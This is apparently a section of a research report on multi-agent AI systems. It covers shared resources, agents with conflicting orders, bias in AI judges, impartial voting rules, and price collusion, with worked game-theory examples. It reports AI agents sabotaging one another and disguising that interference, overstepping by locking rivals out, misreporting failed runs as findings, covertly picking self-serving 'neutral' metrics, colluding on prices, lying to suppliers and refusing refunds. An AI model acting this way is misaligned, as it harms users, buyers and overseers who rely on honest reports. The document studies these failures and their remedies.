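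Instructions were less effective in the group orders. The researchers gave agents house rules, including one against changing another person's items without a message of consent from that person's agent. The share of runs that honoured the request rose from 44 to 58 percent for Opus 5 and from 37 to 61 percent for Sonnet 5. But when agents changed another user's items against the request, more than 90 percent of the changes still broke the consent rule, because they came before any message from that user's agent.

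A technical check on the ordering platform did more. It blocked an order until the agent placing it had read all its messages. When the researchers repeated failed runs without any change, 46 percent succeeded for Opus 5 and 30 percent for Sonnet 5. With the check, 73 percent and 62 percent succeeded. Allowing only a lead to place the order made almost no difference, since a lead can also order before reading its messages.

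The check only ensures that an agent has seen the other users' wishes before it acts, which many of these agents apparently hadn't. It doesn't divide the budget or make agents more considerate. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also found that instructions to be fair often failed when agents competed for scarce resources and nothing in the environment enforced fairness.

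### When all the agents choose alike

Agents can waste a resource even when each would benefit from sharing it well. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each to finish on either of two servers before a deadline. In one test, nine agents still had a job in the last round. The larger server could process six jobs and the smaller one two. All nine had just seen proof that the larger server was working again after a failure.

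In this situation, every agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the larger server. Six jobs finished, three failed, and the smaller server went unused. An agent that expected the other eight to choose the larger server should have picked the smaller one for purely selfish reasons, because doing so would have raised its chance of success from two thirds to certainty. All five models tested left some capacity unused after seeing the proof.

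Giving each agent a different number, without explaining what it was for, led GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to spread out their requests and finish more jobs. Copies of one model with the same information need some difference between them to take different roles. The numbers provide that difference, like a coin toss that settles which of two agents yields in a game of chicken.

Anthropic observed a more extreme case when agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They requested access about 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Limiting how often each agent could ask would probably have prevented this, whatever the agents' α.

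### Three agents with incompatible orders

The agents on the token cluster missed a good plan. In a different experiment, Anthropic had three copies of a model move the same program to different programming languages, and no plan could satisfy all three users. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times for each model and watched each run for four hours.

A run ended by *force* if one agent shut the others out of the system, by *passivity* if all but one gave up, and by *truce* if all three agreed on a way to stop. Some runs never settled. Every model resorted to sabotage at some point, and some agents disguised their interference as routine maintenance or as the work of another agent. One agent considering a lockout noted that it might harm real colleagues, but that an endless fight would make the system unusable.

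Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, while most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a commentary on the results, Mythos 5 reached a truce most often and Sonnet 5 came second.

Mythos 5's truce rate of 98 percent overstates how peaceful it was, because Anthropic counted as truces some runs in which an agent first locked the others out, then reversed this and made peace. More capable models can also take forceful action sooner, so Anthropic doesn't expect greater capability alone to make agents better at settling conflicts.

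Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalated because they failed to consider the other agents' goals. Agents that reached a truce had often realised that the others were following conflicting orders and meant no harm. The models can coordinate when their interests coincide. In another experiment, copies that set prices soon agreed to keep them high.

A higher α would make sabotage less attractive, because the fight damages a program that all three users need, but it wouldn't determine which language the agents should choose. If each user wants a different language and their preferences are equally strong, an impartial agent has no reason to favor any of them, and three impartial agents might all give way. Someone still has to choose, and no agent has authority from the other two users to do so.

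A truce can also fail users. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes runs where Mythos 5 agents settled their conflict with a performance contest. Two of the three agents then abandoned their orders, although their users had never agreed to the contest. In many other truces, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a human to decide, which is a better result even though no user's task gets finished.

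The same commentary calls the experiment a stress test. The researchers chose the conflicting orders and gave every agent full administrative rights, two conditions that rarely occur together in normal use. Behaviour in a real deployment inspired the design, but the results can't show how often such conflicts occur.

Some simple rules would have limited the fight. Without administrative rights, the agents couldn't have disabled one another's accounts. A lock on the program could also have kept two of them out of it. In another project, Anthropic had each agent claim a task by writing a file to a shared folder, so that no other agent would start on it. But a lock favours whichever agent arrives first, regardless of whose order should prevail, just as a first-come merge queue takes fixes in order of arrival, regardless of their value.

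Training agents to give way more readily has risks too. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that agents that defer strongly to a group are more likely to join it in misconduct, while agents that resist others' influence may stick too rigidly to their task and escalate conflicts. Developers publish few tests of either tendency. Apart from some basic tests of multi-agent ability in the report on Opus 5, Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation in developers' published safety reports, a simulated business competition.

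## Can agents be asked to judge their own and each other's work?

When no outside authority decides who should get a shared resource, a rule can let the agents decide. For example, the four agents on the cluster could vote on whose jobs matter most or grade one another's results. Such rules work only if the agents judge neutrally or if the rule stops them from gaining by biased judgements.

### A contest with self-chosen measures

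In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders, some Mythos 5 agents let a performance contest decide which programming language to use. In one run, the agent with orders to use Rust considered proposing that all three agents accept an objective, verifiable criterion. In its private reasoning, it expected Rust to win and called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust beat Go and TypeScript in the contest.

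The criterion was impartial in form, because the same test applied to all three versions and anyone could check the result, but the agent's choice of criterion was partial. Rust programs tend to run fast and use little memory. A test of compile speed might have favoured Go, and a test of how easily the users' colleagues could maintain the program might have favoured TypeScript.

If each agent would win on some measure, choosing the measure decides the winner. Picking at random from the three agents' proposed measures would be fair, but it would also make the winner random. It would be better for someone without a stake to choose the measure or judge the results. In another experiment, Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws and review one another's findings, but a separate agent made the final decision on which findings were new and valid.

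### Do models favour their own work?

A judge with nothing to gain may still favour its own work. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports that early studies found language models systematically preferred their own outputs. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues found that this *self-preference* was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text, and that further training could increase both.

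Many early measurements of models' bias toward their own answers could not separate bias from merit, since a good model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Later researchers therefore looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. But a judge that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to grade answers to it, and will then sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance.

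Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether judges favor their own wrong answers over wrong answers in general by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On one multiple-choice test, Llama 3.3 70B had a 65 percent chance of voting for its own wrong answers and about a 42 percent chance of voting for other models' wrong answers, so only the 23-point difference is evidence of self-preference. Across all their tests, only about a tenth of the measured self-preference remained after this control. Most of the models were from 2024, and the larger ones tended to keep more of their bias.

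Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead paired answers that two other models had scored as almost equally good. Of 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's and three showed little preference either way. More capable judges weren't reliably fairer. However, the two scoring models agreed only moderately, so some of the paired answers may not have been equally good.

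The newest models look worse. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. For every answer, the researchers calculated

D = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it).

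If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it second, D is 2. D was positive for all eight models, with an average of 1.22 places. In simulated conversations with patients, the average was about half as large. Writing good answers doesn't raise D, because both rankings are of the same answer. Random ranking can't explain a positive D for every model either, because it would make D positive for a model with weak answers but negative for one with strong answers.

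A model can also misjudge its own work without comparing it to anyone else's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks from their own work at the research group Epoch AI. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

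### Recognition, taste and belief

Ansari and colleagues' results suggest that a judge can favour its own answer without being told which one it wrote. When they labelled each answer with its author, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. A judge might still favour its own answer because it recognises the text without a label, but *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites two studies that found no consistent ability to do so.

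A judge that seems to favour its own work may just like the style it writes in. Żatuchin reanalysed a 2025 experiment in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model. All five chose GPT-4's descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, while people chose them 36 percent of the time. A model that favoured its own text in particular would choose its own descriptions more often than its general taste and the descriptions' general appeal would predict. Across products, research papers and films, this extra preference averaged 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The data make a preference above about 4 points unlikely.

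These models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin declares an interest as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. But other evidence also suggests that style matters. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference against the verdicts of uninvolved models. According to Żatuchin, it found that rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half.

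The judge's beliefs can have the same effect. A model that believes a certain drug is the best treatment will recommend it and then rank answers that recommend it above the rest. It favours its own answer even if it doesn't recognise the text or prefer the style. This could account for some of the bias in the medical experiment, where the models had to decide what was true as well as how to word it.

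A designer needs to know which of these causes is responsible because the remedies differ. Hiding names doesn't address bias from taste or belief. Excluding the author's own model from the panel removes that model's preference for its own text, but not a taste that all the judges share. Suppose Nadia describes her jobs to the cluster in her own words, while the other three researchers let their agents write the descriptions. Judges from four different companies might all undervalue Nadia's descriptions. Rewriting every description in the same style would probably help more.

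Changing the grading instructions has had mixed results. Yang and colleagues asked judges to compare answers on one quality at a time, which reduced the bias by an average of 31.5 percent. In the medical experiment, however, self-preference persisted whether or not judges had a list of criteria.

### Voting to win

An agent can have any of these biases without wanting to win. One that does want to win can also vote strategically by marking down a strong rival. Leaving out each agent's rating of itself doesn't prevent this. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), which has language models assess one another's answers, points out that an agent's ratings of its competitors still affect its own rank.

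To detect strategic grading, a designer could have the same agents grade the same answers twice, once with a prize for the best-rated author and once without. Agents' preference for their own style should appear both times, while strategic grading should appear only when there is a prize.

*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) offers some indirect evidence. Four competing models voted on which of them had made the worst proposal and would be eliminated. Claude Opus 4 was usually eliminated first and Grok 4 second, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, which matched the models' order on a public leaderboard. So the models apparently didn't use the most obvious strategy, which was to vote out their strongest rivals. Newer models might, since they behave more like selfish players in simple games.

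### Choosing a winner by impartial selection

Some rules remove the reason to vote strategically. Under *impartial selection*, agents nominate one another, and no agent's nominations can affect its own chance of winning. "Impartial" here describes the rule, and the agents may have any α.

Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, give the example of ancient Athenians voting on which citizen to expel. A citizen who feared expulsion had a reason to vote to expel whoever else was likely to get many votes. Cembrano and colleagues see the same problem in proposals to let AI systems vote on which of them are misaligned and should be destroyed.

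*Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of such rules, uses an example with five participants. Suppose they are agents competing for a spare block of tokens. A nominates B, B nominates C, and C, D and E all nominate A. If the agent with the most nominations wins, A wins with three. But if E had nominated C, A and C would be tied with two each. C could then win outright by switching its nomination from A to D, whom no one else nominated.

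Alon, Fischer, Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed the *partition mechanism*, which assigns each agent to group 1 or group 2 by a coin toss. The winner is the member of group 2 with the most nominations from group 1. Agents in group 1 can't win, and nominations by agents in group 2 don't count, so no agent can affect its own chance of winning by changing whom it nominates.

If the coins put B, C and D in group 1 and A and E in group 2, A wins with two counted nominations. If A lands in group 1, it cannot win. Overall, A wins about 41 percent of the time if ties go to a random agent.

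The mechanism guarantees that the winner has, on average, at least a quarter of the highest number of nominations. The agent with the most nominations has a 1/2 chance of being in group 2. Each of its supporters then has a 1/2 chance of being in group 1. With Δ nominations in total, it therefore gets an average of

1/2 × 1/2 × Δ = Δ/4

counted nominations as a member of group 2, and the winner always has at least as many. The guarantee can't be improved for this mechanism, because a single nomination among many agents counts only a quarter of the time.

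Fischer and Klimm's *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) raised the guarantee to one half with the *permutation mechanism*. It puts the agents in a random order and makes the first one the leader. It then considers each of the others in turn, counting only nominations from agents earlier in the order and ignoring any from the current leader. An agent with more nominations than the leader takes the lead, and whoever leads at the end wins. An agent's nomination can count only after that agent has lost the lead or failed to take it, and by then the agent can no longer win.

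Suppose the order is B, D, E, A, C. B leads at first, and neither D nor E has any nominations. A has two, from D and E, and takes the lead. C has only one, from B, so A wins. Over all possible orders, A wins a little more than 60 percent of the time.

No impartial rule can guarantee more than half. Suppose X and Y nominate each other and nobody else nominates anyone. At least one of them, say Y, has a chance of 1/2 or less of being selected. If Y withdraws its nomination of X, Y's chance can't change, even though Y is now the only agent with a nomination.

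Rules that don't use chance do far worse. Such a rule can't select both X and Y. If it leaves out Y, it must still do so when only Y has a nomination. Holzman and Moulin showed that even when every agent must nominate exactly one other, a rule without chance must sometimes select an agent that nobody nominated or pass over one that all the others nominated.

Designers can often do better than the worst case. If every agent makes exactly one nomination, as in the example with five agents, the permutation mechanism guarantees two thirds. If there are many prizes, the best guarantee approaches the full number of nominations. In *PeerNomination*, Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov (2020) designed an impartial rule for choosing several winners without dividing agents into groups. It was more accurate than earlier rules in their tests.

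Cembrano and colleagues add an outside prediction of who deserves to win, which could come from a language model that isn't taking part. If every agent makes one nomination, the designer can put the predicted winner last in the permutation mechanism's order. The rule then selects an agent with the most nominations whenever the prediction is right. When the prediction is wrong, the rule still guarantees half that number of nominations, which limits the damage a biased outside judge can do.

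### Copies, traded votes and careless judges

Impartial selection removes an agent's reason to lie for its own benefit. Fischer and Klimm think it is often reasonable to assume that agents will then nominate whoever they think should win. This assumption is doubtful for partly impartial agents, which may care who wins even when they can't win themselves.

An agent might favour a copy of itself. Under the partition mechanism, a copy in group 1 can nominate a copy in group 2. A designer could prevent this by using a single coin toss to assign all copies of a model to the same group, but this would also rule out honest nominations between copies.

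It is harder to decide which models are close enough to count as copies. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. In nine of 12 pairings between different models built on the Qwen family, the judge favoured the other model. Treating all models in a family as copies would cover such cases, but few nominations would count if nearly all the agents came from one family.

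Agents can also trade votes. Suppose that before the partition mechanism assigns groups, X and Y promise to nominate each other. Each nomination then has a one-in-four chance of counting, so both agents improve their chances. If the designer announces the groups before the agents make any deals, agents in group 2 have no useful vote to offer in return, but they could still offer support in a later round. Academic reviewers can collude even earlier, by bidding to review particular papers, and *CABAL* (2026) simulates such collusion with language-model reviewers.

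An agent that can't affect its own chance of winning has no selfish reason to lie, but also none to judge carefully. *Peer prediction* tries to give it a reason to be careful by rewarding reports that help predict what other agents report. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies this idea to language models. One evaluation with 37,000 questions and three small models took 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 for an ordinary model judge. The reward may not correct a bias that all the agents share, such as a preference for model-written text, because the shared bias also makes their reports easier to predict.

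Agents can vote for the wrong option even when they have no reason to lie and the voting rule is impartial. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and vote on decisions such as whom to hire. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, but groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36 percent.

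## When does concern for fellow agents harm everyone else?

Agents that sell to the same buyers can all gain by competing less, at the buyers' expense. If they care about one another but not about the buyers, they will compete less even without agreeing to.

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each decides how much to sell, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity. If both are selfish, each sells 4, because that is the most profitable reply to a rival who sells 4. The price is then 4, and each seller earns 16. The buyers gain 32, what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay. Total welfare, for sellers and buyers together, is 64.

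Now suppose each seller's agent puts a weight α on the other seller's profit. Selling one more unit lowers the price the other seller gets, and the agent counts part of that loss as its own. In equilibrium each sells 12 / (3 + α) units, so output falls as α rises.

| Payoffs the agents count besides their own | Output | Each seller's profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
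| The other seller's, at half weight | 6.9 | 17.6 | 23.5 | 58.8 |
| The other seller's, at full weight | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| The other seller's and the buyers', at half weight | 9.6 | 11.5 | 46.1 | 69.1 |

When the two sellers give half weight to each other and none to the buyers, the sellers gain about 3.3 between them and the buyers lose about 8.5. If the sellers give each other full weight, they act like a single monopolist. But if they give half weight to both each other and the buyers, output rises above the selfish level, as it does whenever the weight on the buyers is more than half the weight on the other seller.

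When members of a group care about each other, their choices move towards what is best for the group. This doesn't harm outsiders if the choices affect only the members, as when four researchers divide a fixed token budget. But when sellers in a market care about each other, they gain at the buyers' expense, much as a bidder's goodwill towards a rival came at the expense of the auction's seller. Going along with a group can harm outsiders in other settings too. In a 2026 incident that Anderson discusses, agents reasoned that they should carry on with misconduct because their peers were doing it.

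### Why high prices don't prove goodwill

Selfish sellers can reach the same prices if they compete repeatedly. Suppose each sells 3.4 units, as agents with an α of 1/2 would, but both go back to selling 4 forever if either sells more. Neither gains by selling more if δ, their weight on the next round's payoff, is at least 0.31. With a δ of at least 0.53, they can sustain the monopoly outcome of 3 each. Economists call this *tacit collusion* when the sellers do it without communicating.

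Copies of one model can also keep prices high by making the same choice. If a selfish agent expects its copy to sell the same amount it does, it compares only outcomes where both sell equal amounts. The most profitable of these is again for each to sell 3, and the agents can reach it in a single round.

A designer can test which cause is responsible by changing the game. If the agents know which round is the last, selfish ones have no reason to hold back in it, while considerate ones still do. Replacing one seller with a different model should weaken the effect if it comes from copying.

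Adding sellers also makes collusion harder for selfish sellers, but it does little to offset the effect of goodwill. With eight selfish sellers instead of two, the δ needed for the monopoly outcome rises from 0.53 to 0.72, because each seller has more to gain by deviating. If they don't collude, they sell 10.7 units in total. But eight sellers whose agents give one another half weight sell only 7.7 units, fewer than two selfish sellers would without colluding. New entrants like these would therefore be little help to a regulator who relies on competition to lower prices.

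### Pricing experiments

The most detailed evidence on causes comes from Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and was instructed to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was a computer.

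Prices ended well above the level that selfish firms would choose in a single round. The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Profits came close to a monopolist's when the instructions repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more.

The agents' written plans sometimes mentioned the danger of a price war. The researchers reset finished runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the agent then set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods. Selfish players sustain cooperation this way in repeated games, so the agents could have done this without caring about each other. Fear of price wars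 may be only part of the explanation, since just 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the plans mentioned price wars.

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2 and when the firms use different pricing algorithms. So copying can't be the whole explanation either.

The cause is harder to identify in Anthropic's pricing experiment from August 2026. Three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit, bought a product at the same wholesale price and competed to sell it. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When they had no direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

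The agent's remark about margins suggests self-interest, but Anthropic presents the result as an example of what happens when agents act alike. Both could be true, because a seller gains little from a price cut that every other seller sees at once on a public board, and similar agents are likely to draw that same conclusion. Similarity doesn't always lead to cooperation, though. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

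Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested the effect of similarity directly by varying which models competed. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods without communicating. They used cheap models from four developers, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Lee measured collusion by

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

When all four sellers used the same model, Δ averaged 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.72 for the Gemini model and 0.24 for the DeepSeek model. The GPT model's prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, so its sellers lost customers and made no extra profit. These prices hurt buyers, but they were a mistake by the sellers rather than successful collusion.

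On average, markets with different models weren't significantly more competitive than single-model markets, which suggests that copying wasn't the main cause. Only the market with one seller from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini started with the highest price and the others followed.

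Gemini earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that followed it. They priced a few cents lower, and once the market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. Either generosity to its rivals or slowness to respond could explain this. Running the game with a known last round would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Cartels among vending machines

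In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year, each trying to make as much money as it can. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. According to Reece (2026), quoting the news site TechCrunch, all three were paying $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

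Self-interest explains both the offer and the betrayal. If buyers always chose the cheapest machine, a seller at the agreed price would make 65 cents on a third of the drinks, while a seller at $2.14 would make 64 cents on all of them. The betrayal saved buyers only a cent per drink. Goodwill doesn't explain the agents' behavior, because an agent that cared about the others would hardly have betrayed them at once, and neither does copying, because the models came from three different developers.

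Models have differed from one release to the next in how readily they collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose collusion in games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either.

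Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused to give customers refunds, so its refusal to fix prices looks more like following a specific rule than caring about everyone affected. The three newest models played only four arena games, all against one another, so we don't know how they would respond to a competitor that kept proposing a cartel. A marketplace operator would have to test each new release, preferably against such a competitor.

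### Limiting what sellers can see and say

Closing private channels prevents explicit agreements, but the agents in Anthropic's experiment coordinated without one. The operator could also hide sellers' prices from one another, so that they couldn't easily notice or punish a price cut.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares different ways of deploying pricing agents. Some agents saw a full history that included rivals' prices and set a new price every period. When they played one another, they could keep prices high even in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Other agents received summaries of their own profits and every 25 periods chose probabilities for different prices. Prices moved towards the competitive level when these agents played one another.

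The two deployments differed in several ways, so hiding rivals' prices may account for only part of the effect. Hiding prices may also fail if only some sellers lose access to them. In mixed markets, an agent that saw its rival's prices could set a high price, and an agent without that access could learn to stay just below it. Both prices could then remain above cost.

Hiding prices has other drawbacks. Buyers need to see prices, so a seller's agent could pose as a buyer to see them too. A seller may also be able to infer a rival's price cut from a fall in its own sales. If agents avoid undercutting each other out of goodwill, hiding prices does nothing, because they aren't acting out of fear of punishment.

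Blocking communication everywhere would also prevent useful cooperation. The agents on the token cluster need to tell one another which jobs matter, and these conversations could look much like sellers dividing up customers. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) lists separating harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation as an open problem in this field. A designer could decide which channels to close by asking who loses when the agents using them agree.

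### Mixing models

Lee's results suggest that which models sellers use matters more than whether the models differ, so requiring different models, a natural remedy for copying, isn't enough. Mixing two models that both tend to hold prices high may not help, and adding one that sets a high price for others to follow can make things worse. In a related experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found about as much collusion between models from different developers as between copies of one model.

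Testing each model only against copies of itself isn't enough either, so an operator would need to test the combinations of models that are likely to meet. Claude sellers colluded most when all the sellers in a market were Claude, but in mixed markets they lowered their prices when rivals did and reduced collusion.

### Penalties and published rules

A fine deters selfish sellers from colluding if the expected fine exceeds their gain from collusion. In the two-seller example, each seller earns 2 more per round under the monopoly outcome than under competition. If a regulator detects collusion in one round out of five, the fine must exceed 10.

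The regulator also has to decide what counts as collusion. As Lee notes, antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and sellers that hold back out of goodwill, or because they are copies of each other, may never have made one. Punishing whichever firm raised its price first would miss the firms that profited most, since Gemini's followers earned more than Gemini did. Regulators can still hold companies responsible for what their software does. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Justice Department, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted in Fish and colleagues).

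A *leniency* rule lets a member of a cartel escape punishment by reporting it. Suppose a regulator has a 20 percent chance of discovering a cartel of two sellers and would fine each of them 10. A seller who reports avoids an expected fine of 2 but raises the other seller's expected fine from 2 to 10. If we ignore the profits each expects from continuing the cartel, a selfish agent would report, but an agent with an α above 1/4 towards its partner would not, because the partner's extra expected loss of 8 would matter more to it than its own saving of 2. Leniency therefore works best on cartels whose members don't care about each other.

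Rules in a prompt have worked poorly when agents are also told to maximise profit. Huang, Jiang and colleagues found that sellers could drift into tacit collusion without a communication channel, and that unenforced warnings often failed to stop them, just as instructions to be fair had failed.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested how enforcement affects collusion. They built on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), which found that language-model sellers divided markets between themselves without communicating. In the game, two sellers choose how much of several products to supply, and each can leave some products to the other. The researchers ran it 90 times under each of three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and published rules with sanctions.

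The published rules listed the legal kinds of conduct, the penalty for each violation and how a seller could return to good standing. Software checked public market results for signs of collusion, applied the penalties and kept a permanent log, but it didn't directly change the agents' decisions. Severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs without rules to 5.6 percent with enforcement, while the ban in the prompt produced no reliable improvement.

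Enforcement based on market results has the advantage of needing no evidence of a conversation or a motive. But the main measures of collusion were how far the sellers specialised and how concentrated each market became. Sellers could divide both products evenly and still keep prices high, so a real operator would have to monitor prices as well.

### Making collusion unprofitable for the whole group

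A mechanism resists coalitions if no group of agents can gain by acting together. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism fails this test, since Nadia's and Viktor's agents could exaggerate together and pay nothing. A simple price ceiling passes the test in the case of the two sellers.

Suppose the marketplace forbids prices above 4. At any price up to 4, the two sellers can earn at most 32 together, which they already earn as selfish competitors, so they would gain nothing by forming a cartel. Concern for each other does no harm either. While total output is below 8, the price stays at the ceiling, so an agent that sells another unit earns 4 more without lowering the other seller's profit. Agents with any α from 0 to 1 will therefore sell 8 units in total, whether or not they are copies.

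The operator needs to know roughly what the competitive price would be, but it doesn't need to know α. A ceiling below the sellers' costs would drive them out of the market. A ceiling of 5 would leave some room for collusion and might even help the sellers collude by giving them an obvious price to settle on.

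## Who decides how impartial an agent is, and does impartiality pay?

A developer sets an agent's weight on others, α, through training, and whoever deploys the agent can change it with a sentence in a prompt. Both have interests of their own, so the designer of the rules needs to know what weight they would choose.

In the market with two sellers, where the price is 12 minus total output, both sellers earned more when their agents gave each other half weight. But each owner chooses only their own agent. If only the first owner picks an agent with α = 1/2, that agent sells 2.4 units, its selfish rival sells 4.8, and the price is 4.8.

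| First owner's agent | Second owner's agent | First owner earns | Second owner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| selfish | selfish | 16 | 16 |
| half weight on rival | selfish | 11.5 | 23.0 |
| selfish | half weight on rival | 23.0 | 11.5 |
| half weight on rival | half weight on rival | 17.6 | 17.6 |

Whatever the other owner does, a selfish agent earns its owner more. Choosing an agent is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in its own right.

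Huang and colleagues argue that concern for others can benefit each individual agent, but they assume that all agents share the same weight. They compare the top and bottom rows of the table, and no single owner can move from one to the other. They recognise this problem and warn that selfish agents can exploit considerate ones unless agents can verify one another's cooperativeness.

### Choosing an agent for its effect on the rival

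Owners can also choose weights other than 0 and 1/2. In the 1980s John Vickers and other economists studied *strategic delegation*, in which an owner gives a manager an aim different from the owner's own to change how rivals behave. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models two owners who care only about profit. Each decides how much to reward their manager for profit and how much for sales, and the managers then compete, knowing each other's contracts. The owners almost never tell their managers to maximise profit alone. If the managers choose quantities, each owner rewards sales, because a rival that expects an aggressive competitor will produce less.

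In *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, Miller and Pazgal (2001) let each owner choose α, the weight its agent puts on the rival's profit. If we apply their approach to the two sellers, an owner facing a selfish agent does best with an α of −1. This fully spiteful agent sells 6 units and its rival cuts back to 3, so its owner earns 18 and the other owner earns 9. If both owners choose strategically, each picks an α of −1/3 and earns 13.5. With selfish agents, each owner would earn 16, but buyers would gain only 32 instead of 40.5.

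The result reverses when sellers set prices, because a seller that raises its price encourages its rival to do the same. Suppose each seller's sales are 12 minus its own price plus half the rival's price. Selfish agents each charge 8 and earn 64. By Miller and Pazgal's formula, strategic owners both choose an α of 1/3, and their agents each charge 9 and earn 67.5. An owner who does this alone still gains slightly, earning 64.3, but the selfish rival earns 66.9. Sklivas (1987) found the same general pattern, in which delegation makes quantity competition fiercer and price competition more collusive.

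Owners of price-setting AI agents may therefore have a selfish reason to make the agents considerate towards competitors. Fershtman and Judd note that rewarding a manager for a competitor's profits might be illegal, because it so clearly helps firms collude. But in their model an owner can soften price competition just by discouraging sales, and instructing an AI agent to protect margins could have the same effect without mentioning the competitor.

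### Concern for customers

An agent that also cares about customers affects its owner's profits differently. Suppose owners in the quantity market can choose between a selfish agent and a broadly considerate one, which gives half weight to both the rival and the buyers.

| Agents | First owner earns | Second owner earns | Buyers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Only the first broadly considerate | 18 | 9 | 40.5 |
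| Both broadly considerate | 11.5 | 11.5 | 46.1 |

The broadly considerate agent is now the better choice whatever the other owner does. It sells more because it cares about customers, and its rival sells less in response, as it would against a spiteful agent. Both owners earn less than they would with selfish agents, but total welfare rises. Competition between owners can therefore encourage the use of agents that care about customers, even where it eliminates concern for rivals.

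In the price-setting market, an agent that charges less out of concern for its customers leads its rival to charge less too, and the first agent's owner loses money. Owners therefore have a reason to want agents that care about competitors but not customers, which is the worst combination for buyers.

### When rivals can't see what an agent cares about

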